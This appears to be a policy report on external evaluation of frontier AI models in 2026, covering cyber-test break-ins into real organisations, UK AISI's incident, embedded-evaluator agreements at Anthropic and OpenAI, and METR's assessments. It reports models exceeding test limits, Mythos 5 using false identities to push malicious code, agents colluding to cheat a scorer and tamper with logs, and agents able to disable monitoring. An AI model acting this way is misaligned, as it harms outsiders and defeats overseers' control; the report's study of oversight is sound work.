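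Restricting whom evaluators can talk to can hinder an evaluation more than restricting their equipment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, on the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November. She said that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

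Her objection is persuasive as it applies to interviews. Internal messages contain a lot of unrelated private material, so it is reasonable to refuse to open all of them. But OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss the system under review.

### Cyber tests that reached real organisations

Hurel and colleagues deal mainly with people who misuse their access. They mention that a model may misbehave on its own, but the matrix has no column for a model that attacks outsiders during a test.

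After OpenAI disclosed the July breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests used environments from Irregular, a security firm that works for several leading developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

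Neither company had noticed, nor had the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The earliest known break-in therefore happened about six months before anyone spotted the problem.

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case two days later. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names Meta. Google's cases dated from May.

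| Models | Who ran or supplied the test | What failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (early version), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Anthropic, with environments from Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | Four incidents, including malicious software that ran on 15 real systems |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | Same | A model broke into a real website |
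| Meta models | Irregular | Same | Models compromised outside organisations |
| A Google Gemini model | Irregular | Same | The model entered three companies' systems |
| Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Internet access was deliberate, but the limits and monitoring were too weak | 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that had the same name as a real company or website. Searching for the name before the test would have caught the overlap. Four competing developers also relied on the same supplier, so a weakness in its environments affected all of them.

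Google had told the affected companies and federal authorities about the break-ins, but confirmed them publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google thought it didn't need to disclose them publicly because the model had stopped by itself and done no damage. That is a poor reason for silence, because other developers were using the same supplier and could have checked their own tests. But Google says it learned of the break-ins from Irregular only in late July, so an announcement would have come too late to prevent the other known cases.

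Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and that no issues remained open. Security experts criticized its public review. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the review added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

**The UK AISI case** was different because the institute had deliberately given models internet access, so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models went beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no resulting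 harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

UK AISI had not told the models how they could use the internet, and it had no monitor that could stop a run in progress. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to finish within the rules. But models also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

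Anthropic at first called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour, but later withdrew that judgement. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to stop when a test goes wrong.

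### What the companies and UK AISI changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day its review began. Its internal tests resumed first. By 31 August it had also resumed outside cyber tests of unreleased models, under new conditions that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. They cover every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

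- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the main test, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and the evaluator confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as orders rather than as facts about the environment.
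- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model breaks the limits.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

In its account of the Irregular and UK AISI cases, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring, login details and reporting. Irregular told OpenAI that it had added safeguards to its environment. Google also changed its testing process with Irregular, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, which gives no details of the changes.

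UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each cyber test. It is also adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. Security expert Bruce Schneier called AISI's lessons "good" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Fewer accidents or narrower scrutiny?

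The new rules take almost nothing away from the tests in Irregular's environments, because those tests should have been offline anyway. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

Tests that need the internet are harder to secure. According to CyberScoop, Irregular itself argues that evaluators can't fully measure a model's hacking ability without internet access. UK AISI's test also revealed that the model was willing to deceive strangers, which the institute had not expected. A test without internet access might have missed this, and the developer might then have released the model with safeguards that were too weak.

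Simulations can recover part of what evaluators lose. In one that Anthropic built around a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they believed the systems were real.

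Even so, strangers did not agree to take part in these experiments, and in several of UK AISI's cases only an alert person prevented a worse outcome. A sealed test should be the default even if it sometimes underestimates what a model can do. The developer can allow for that by assuming an attacker with internet access would do somewhat better.

The rules limit scrutiny where they let a developer decide which realistic tests an outsider can run. Anthropic has good reason to want some control over these tests, because its unreleased model could damage outside systems. But a developer could also use safety as an excuse to block an embarrassing test. If it refuses internet access, it should explain why in writing and let the evaluator publish the refusal. Live monitoring is less of a concern under Anthropic's rules, because the evaluator runs the monitor and the developer doesn't have to see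 the tests.

Limits on interviews and on access to internal messages may protect trade secrets, but they would not have prevented any of these break-ins, so a developer shouldn't cite the accidents of 2026 to justify them. The first recommendation in RUSI's own summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

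### Precautions that cost little

The easiest precaution is to have someone other than the environment's builder check that the environment is offline. Tools the model needs can go on a local server, so that it has no reason to download them. The evaluator should also search for every invented company name and web address to make sure none of them belongs to anyone.

The model needs a permitted way to give up. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. A button that ends the run would not weaken a test of hacking ability, and an evaluator can count pressing it as a failure to solve the task.

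Monitors should block forbidden network traffic whatever explanation the model gives. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

To protect secrets, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give the evaluator a separate copy to fine-tune there, and set every login to expire when the work ends. The contract should require each side to report a breach within a fixed number of hours. It should also let the evaluator warn its other clients about a fault in a shared environment without naming the developer that found it.

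## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before autumn 2026, outside evaluators usually had a few weeks with a model and little contact with the people who built it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise the same day. Both companies have since signed agreements with evaluators, and so far Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise.

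### The September pledges

Amodei said evaluators such as METR would be able to verify that Anthropic follows its safety commitments and assess how well its models are aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. An aligned model behaves as its developer intends. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio. The blogger thezvi describes Anthropic's pledge as "employee-level access".

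These phrases could describe broad or narrow access, because access can vary widely among employees of the same company. A new engineer may be able to message anyone in the company but have no permission to use an unreleased model. In its open letter six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum suggested a more exact standard. Evaluators would get the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and could talk to relevant employees one to one. The only exceptions would protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

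A good reason to have evaluators inside the company is that an evaluator who sees only the final model can't check how the company developed it or used it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. How much harm it does then depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

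OpenAI began to give details on 22 September, when it published a document on what outsiders should assess. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that much of the document rests on "safety claims", which are specific assertions about a model that can be tested with evidence. OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine whether the evidence supports its claims, whether its teams kept to the conditions in its safety cases, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and the option to request redactions.

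Publication was a difficult subject in the negotiations. Reuters reported in mid-October, in a story carried by NDTV, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For instance, how a company rewarded a model in training may explain why the model deceives people.

### The terms side by side

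The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI. OpenAI also signed with METR and Goodfire, but they have described their terms in less detail. Dashes mark unclear terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI approves |
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks |
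| Models and records | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Conversations with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers |
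| Internal messaging | – | No | No |
| Payment | None | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
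| Disputes | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Appeal to executives and a board committee; Transluce may say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October as the top level of a system with three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
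- **Tier 2:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
- **Tier 3:** evaluators have similar publication rights to those in Tier 2, along with access like an employee's.

METR was the only evaluator in Tier 3 when Anthropic made the announcement. SecureBio, in Tier 1, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the new review. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, including its deal with Accenture, which has large commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face.

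The six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This rule is generous because it makes sharing the default, with only three exclusions: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

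The first two exclusions are easy to justify, but the one on architecture could cause problems. A model's design partly determines whether it reasons in text that people can read or in internal values that they can't. If Anthropic changed its models in a way that made their reasoning harder to monitor, METR would need to know at least that. Anthropic could address this by answering specific questions about architecture without handing over the full details.

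METR may see many things that it can't publish. Anthropic can require it to redact information in certain categories, which the company describes as narrow and defined in advance. Anthropic says it keeps information from the public mainly because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The commercial category deserves the most scrutiny, because training and computing power are also central to judging how dangerous the next model will be.

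METR's main protection is its right to contest redactions in public. It can describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself. This makes it embarrassing for Anthropic to abuse redactions, which is probably as much as a voluntary contract can achieve. The right may soon matter, because Anthropic heavily redacted a METR report in November, although that study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR has also promised to describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access in its report.

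Anthropic also set out four conditions that an evaluator of frontier models should meet. The evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. It also needs financial and operational independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Anthropic's Tier 1 evaluators don't meet the last condition, because they need approval to publish. That may be acceptable for a narrow review of biological weapons, where publishing details could be dangerous, but a Tier 1 report deserves less weight than one from METR.

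METR's team is also small for a company of Anthropic's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results, and he thinks Anthropic should admit more evaluators as its models become more capable. Six people can't look at everything, but they can still learn a lot if they choose what to examine and don't announce their choices far ahead, because staff then can't know which records the team will check.

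### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement also includes common protocols on matters such as on-site security, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems.

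**Apollo** has the most ambitious assignment. It will test four claims about "subversion", by which it means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on them:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them internally.
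4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Each will state its methods, its conclusions and the questions Apollo could not assess.

These claims are well chosen because a clear counterexample could refute any of them, but confirming them will be much harder. Confirming the claim about internal use, for instance, depends on how complete OpenAI's records are, and OpenAI has disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An absence of recorded attempts would therefore be weak evidence unless Apollo could also show that the monitors were working. Apollo will have access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which should help, but it would also need to check a sample of unflagged activity.

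Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) avoids calling the work a full embedded evaluation. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued that meaningful outside testing required employee-level access. It accepted less access from OpenAI but got the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

**METR** will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from the relevant checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments for that run, within the agreed access and resources. They have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI intends it to be broader than a recent exercise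 in which the two stress-tested a monitor together, but they have not settled its scope.

METR therefore has wide access at Anthropic but access to only one training run at OpenAI. Doubts about METR's competence or security can't easily explain the difference, since OpenAI trusts it with records from its largest run. The narrow study lets METR examine that run in detail, but a favourable result would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other models or the many ways it uses them.

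**Transluce** will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). OpenAI's staff rely on those tests to judge models, so if the tests miss deception, every safety case that cites them is weaker than it looks. Transluce will see a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and can use some of its own tools.

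**Goodfire** will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it the least independent of the four.

### Conversations, attestation and the dismissed researchers

Anthropic's rules allow staff to talk to METR by default, while OpenAI's rules rely on a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the list. That helps an evaluator who knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

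Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI gives a formal attestation, an official statement confirming what Apollo learned. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public report. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked about the subject, which may identify the person if few people know about it. It would be safer to let Apollo take such information to the board's safety committee without naming its source, and let the committee demand an answer from the company.

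The fear of being identified is realistic at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang worked on alignment.

OpenAI said the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A later statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denies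 firing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it encourages such debates.

The researchers give a different account. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, and he denies doing so. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers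 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

We can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious leak that, like many employers, it prefers not to discuss, and the researchers may not know everything the company found. But OpenAI has described the breach only in general terms, so outsiders can't check its account. Korbak also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's agreement with METR in November is some evidence against that, although the agreement is narrow.

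Whichever account is correct, it involves contact with an outside evaluator, and other employees will have noticed. Anyone unsure what they may tell Apollo now has a strong reason to say nothing. Written rules listing what employees may not share, like Anthropic's three exclusions, would reduce this problem, as would a promise not to punish anyone who follows them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, but only for evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them.

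### What can reach the public

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is very broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Apollo's terms include a useful limit, which is that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, though it can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence for that finding.

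The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Transluce will work with at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. OpenAI has a fair argument for some secrecy, because competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do. But the company often uses its most capable models internally for months before releasing them, if it releases them at all. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Under Transluce's terms, the public report could not include a similar finding about a model that OpenAI kept for internal use. A better clause would let the evaluator publish once the model is released or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes sooner.

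Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority can still learn of problems with an internal model. Disputes between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redactions go to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This access to the committee is one of the best terms in any of the agreements, because directors would otherwise depend on management for information. But it doesn't replace publication, since regulators and other developers won't know what the committee has read.

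### METR's October proposals

METR published its ideas about such assessments on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. NDTV reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic's terms nearly meet these requests. Its staff can talk to METR freely on most subjects, and METR can describe its access and the redactions. Timing may still be a problem, because a developer can weaken a report considerably by taking three months to review it. OpenAI's pilots do well on openness about limits but badly on private interviews.

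METR also proposed a method for assessing alignment that goes well beyond its current work at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, the aim was to understand the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Ideally, evaluators could use the same code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar problems, such as the code for training models and the developer's simulation tools. METR envisaged a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, it had also asked to analyse internal incidents and used the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than this.

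*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which eight researchers published in September, recommends giving evaluators more time and more access. Assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. The paper also recommends that evaluators cover three subjects from the start: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots deal mostly with alignment. The second METR assessment would add monitoring, but none of the four is mainly about agents' permissions, which is surprising after the Hugging Face attack.

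### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics say the same about the other pilots. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who had objected to the limits on interviews and internal messages, calls the scope of the evaluators' access "very narrow". Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, describes METR's assignment as "extremely narrow", though he considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

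Balesni's criticism is somewhat more credible because he saw part of the negotiations. He says that in the week he left, evaluators were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. All three dismissed researchers see the November announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and they argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support much of what they say.

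thezvi adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's September document had included a version of that question, since it asked whether teams kept to the conditions of a safety case. Amodei's pledge also mentioned it, and METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it publish on the company's practices and incidents. For many readers this is the most important thing an insider could find out. A promise to pause a dangerous training run, for example, is worth little if nobody outside can tell whether the company kept it.

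Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI says embedded evaluations have no standards yet and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

The argument about standards is weak. Evaluators and researchers had published several detailed proposals by the time OpenAI signed, including Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier. No official standard existed, but OpenAI didn't need one to let evaluators talk to more employees.

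The promise to deepen access is more believable because part of it is specific. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect decisions to release them. The two organisations have not finalised the details. Starting with a small pilot is also normal when outsiders will handle a company's most sensitive records, and a failed pilot could set back the idea of giving outsiders such access.

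Even so, Altman promised more than a pilot in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement links the assessments to the White House accord, and thezvi notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires only that an outside auditor or evaluator assess a company's controls, which is a much easier promise to keep. If OpenAI measures itself against the accord, it could stop at roughly the current level of access and claim to have done what it agreed to do.

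Other developers have committed to less. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluators. Google and Musk's xAI have also signed the White House accord, but it doesn't require them to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The first evidence on how OpenAI's terms work in practice should come in 2027. Transluce's six weeks will run into January, and if Apollo began when it announced its pilot, its four months will end in mid-March. Both have the right to tell the public about limits on their work, and Transluce's promised list of declined requests should show where OpenAI refused access.

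## Three METR assessments compared

METR had published three other assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026. The least access it had was an ordinary connection to one model, and the most was months of work with a company's internal data. The comparison is rough because the assessments also covered different questions.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Hugging Face breach | Acceleration at Anthropic |
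|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do? | What did OpenAI's agents do, and why? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI? |
| Time | Ten business days | Six days on site in all | 12 August to 29 October |
| Access | The model, through an API | Records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews |
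| Method | Five tasks | Reading records, largely with the help of AI agents | Statistics, interviews and judgement |
| Developer's power over the text | Could review and edit the summary | Could redact | Could redact anything non-public |

### Claude Opus 5.5

Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR tested it for ten business days through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send inputs to a model and collect its replies. That was half the time that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most serious risks.

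This access let METR see what the model did instead of relying on Anthropic's scores. But five tasks provide little evidence of how reliable a model is. Suppose a model tries five equally hard tasks once each and succeeds every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is *p*⁵, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.55. A perfect score would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the model succeeds more than about 55% of the time. If it failed all five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Repeating each task many times would measure the model's success rate on those five tasks more precisely, but the evaluator would still have to guess how it would do on others.

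The assessment's narrow scope, which left out the model's alignment, is a bigger concern than Anthropic's right to edit, because METR had the final say over its summary.

Evaluators also can't use API access to find out what a model is doing for the company that built it. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up from AI at 1.5 times or more. To check such a figure, METR would need to know how Anthropic's researchers use the model, how much computing power they have and how good their unreleased models are, none of which it could learn from five tasks.

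### The breach of Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents had behaved and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

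According to Greenblatt's own post on the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and "thousands" of agents, but the investigators' count of agents is more reliable. Nearly 700 of the agents coordinated the attack itself, according to AFP.

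The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents want the answers, a developer can store them somewhere safer, but if they want to fool the grader, the same behaviour could appear in any test or training run with an automatic score. An outsider with API access could have shown that one of these models was good at hacking, but would have needed OpenAI's records to find out that hundreds of agents had organised themselves over several days and what they wrote about their reasons.

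Even if the three investigators had read those records for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. This is a sensible way to find important passages, which a person can then read in full. It is less reliable for establishing that something never happened, because an AI agent may overlook or misunderstand a message, and people can check only a sample of its work.

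OpenAI defined the incident as the week of 7–13 July, but Wijk and colleagues covered the period from 26 June. The earlier period matters in an investigation of motives because agents may have learned to cooperate or cheat well before they attacked anyone.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report but seems to have used it lightly. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is more useful to readers than a general notice that the company reviewed the text. Some critics still objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted evaluators to have the access and editorial freedom that US air crash investigators have.

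METR itself wants more for a full investigation of causes. According to The Decoder, it thinks investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or rebuild the environments in which the incident happened
- interview staff
- use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents

Better still, researchers could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. That would test a cause directly, whereas reading an agent's messages shows only what it wrote at the time. METR accepts that narrower investigations can give the public basic facts sooner, as the six-day investigation did. Causes still matter because, as Axios reports, researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

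### How much METR saw at Anthropic

The third assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a whole company. It estimates how much AI systems have already sped up the development of their successors at Anthropic. If that speedup becomes large, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see:

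- benchmark scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trains and runs its models, and how that has changed
- computing power used for training in different areas
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much AI helps each team
- the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents
- documents on research that AI had done without human help
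- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews had a wide scope but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably made the study much better, but it also made METR dependent on the company's experts to learn what data existed and how to interpret it.

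The study was separate from Anthropic's embedded programme and gave the company broader rights over the text, since it could redact any non-public information.

### From benchmark scores to 1.9

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, as described in the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years because old models fail almost every question and new ones answer almost all of them correctly.

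In a common form of that theory, a model with capability *C* should get this share of a benchmark right:

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as models improve. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, and a model can get a score without taking every test.

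METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier trend that Anthropic fitted to its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. If that were the old rate, the new rate would be about 26 points a year. METR, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, says Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year roughly equals its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

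Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October.

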